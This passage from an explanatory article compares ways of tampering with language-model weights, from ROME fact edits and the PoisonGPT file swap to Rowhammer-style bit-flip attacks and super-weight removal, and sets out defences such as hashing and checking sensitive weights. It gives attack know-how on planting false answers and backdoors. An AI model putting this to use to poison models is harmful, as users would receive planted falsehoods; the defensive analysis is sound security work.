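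The name neurons in Qwen2.5-7B overlap similarly. In the list that Yona and colleagues published, one neuron ranks first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, another for both Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third for both Japan and the Empire of Japan.

Researchers have had some success dividing a matrix into parts with more separate effects. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), removing selected parts of a matrix in Qwen3-8B concentrated the effect on the intended internal feature 6.7 times as much as removing the same number of random parts. With several target features, the ratio was 11.1. A rival method did slightly worse than random removal. The test measured the model's internal features, not its answers to questions, so it does not show that anyone could change one fact this selectively.

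### 67 million numbers and a few dozen flips

A ROME edit is local, changing one matrix in one layer. In GPT-J, that matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864 entries. The edit can alter all of them, so it is not sparse, although 16-bit rounding may erase the smallest changes. Because the edit is low-rank, it can be described with only 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers.

In 16-bit form, the matrix takes up an eighth of a gigabyte. The highest flip rate in the *GPUThor* tests, about 378,000 per gigabyte on an RTX A5000 with error correction off, would produce about 47,000 flips in that space. Even if each flip hit a different weight, more than 99.9 percent of the weights would stay the same. The attacker also could not choose which weights changed.

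| Change | Stored numbers altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROME edit to GPT-J | Up to 67,108,864 | One chosen false answer |
| *ROBBIN* on 8-bit image classifiers | Up to 434 | A backdoor |
| Lin and colleagues (Groundhog) | About 6–120 | Answers that run too long |
| *TFL* | 1–32 | One or two chosen false answers |
| Removal of a super weight | 1 | A broken model |

The ROME edit alters over two million times as many numbers as the largest successful attack in TFL, and the extra numbers make it more precise. The edit affects each input in proportion to how closely that input matches the edit's target, and the match depends on all 16,384 entries of the input. If inputs pointed in random directions, two of them would typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128, so an unrelated subject would receive less than 1 percent of the intended change. Real inputs are less evenly spread, and related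 subjects overlap much more.

A flip responds to only one entry of the input, so a handful of flips cannot pick out a target this finely.

The precise edit therefore suits an attacker who can write whole files, like PoisonGPT's makers, or large stretches of memory, like an intruder who controls the host machine. An attacker who depends on weak memory cells can make only sparse changes, which can produce a chosen answer but have damaged other answers more than the precise edit does.

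### Small changes and checks

A sound hash catches one altered bit as surely as a billion, as long as it covers the copy that the attacker changed.

How well tests of a model's answers detect tampering depends on how many prompts the change affects, which has little to do with how many weights it alters. ROME can change millions of weights and affect almost no benchmark questions, while a single super weight affects every prompt. Some tests understate the damage even when every prompt is affected. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The test compares four fixed answers and doesn't require the model to write one, so a model that could no longer produce sensible text still got a mediocre score.

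| Case | Other answers | Who could make the change | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Little changed, on a weak test | Anyone able to edit and upload a model file | Comparing the file's hash with the original's |
| *TFL* | Apparent loss of factual knowledge | Someone with the full weights and suitable weak cells in the victim's memory | Hashing the weights in memory |
| *SBFA* | Scores of zero in bfloat16 | Someone with the full weights and one suitable weak cell | Hashing the weights in memory, or using the model |

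### Sparse models and memory tables

Researchers have built some models in which individual weights or entries have clearer jobs, though for reasons other than security.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One model used nine connections between 12 units to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the units that a task needed, performance on that task fell severely.

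*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues tested one kind of attack, which changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Their model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the text so far, so they predicted that a very long list would cause errors. It did, and the same attack worked on ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers did not test whether someone could plant a wrong answer by altering weights. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect the approach to reach the level of leading models.

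Memory layers are closer to a table of facts. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes a layer with several million key-value pairs. For each token, the model uses only the values whose keys match best.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used such a table to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. They replaced one feed-forward block of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each new fact, they trained only the slots that the model used often for that fact and rarely for ordinary text.

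Teaching the model 1,000 trivia facts by training only selected slots lowered its score on a separate set of questions by 11 percent. Training all the weights lowered the score by 89 percent, and LoRA, a common low-rank method, lowered it by 71 percent. A single fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots, though training 25 was enough for some facts, such as the name of the cat in the British comedy *Rising Damp*. Those 25 slots still contain 25,600 numbers, about 800 times as many as the largest successful attack in TFL changed.

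*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished their training, and reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

The most localized edit is in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), which examines models with an addressable memory. Rewriting one row of the memory always changed the chosen fact. The new fact also carried over to questions that combined it with another fact in at least 97.9 percent of cases, far more often than ROME's edits do in ordinary models. But the edit also changed between 6 and 30 percent of the other facts in the same part of the memory. Rewriting 320 rows changed 78 to 92 percent of them.

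All these edits to memory tables were updates made by people with full access to the model. Lin and colleagues did not test tampering by an attacker.

### Guarding the sensitive places first

A defender can use the same knowledge as an attacker. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a model once and looking for unusually large values, and Apple has published their positions for several open models. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 different texts and found nine positions that produced the largest values every time, so a defender would not have to search again for each prompt. The published list has between one and six super weights per model, so a program could compare them with their correct values before every answer using very little computation.

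This protects against only some of the ways to break a model, because a bit flip can also make an ordinary weight enormous. A check for values outside a layer's normal range would catch many such flips but would miss TFL's, which stay within that range.

Protecting a few parts of the model is less useful against an attacker who wants it to give a specific false answer. ROME worked at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so protecting one layer would leave the attacker many others. In Qwen3-8B, protecting the output layer made TFL need more bit flips but did not stop it. The extra flips are a real obstacle in memory with few weak cells, but they are no obstacle to someone who can edit the model file.

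*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examines whether edits to different facts depend on the same small set of weights. The method trains a single mask to reverse many known edits while setting as few weights as possible to zero, then applies the mask to edits not used in training. A mask that worked on any edit would let a defender undo a planted answer without knowing which fact had changed.

An operator who has the correct weights could check the few most sensitive ones before each answer and periodically hash the whole model to detect changes to the rest.
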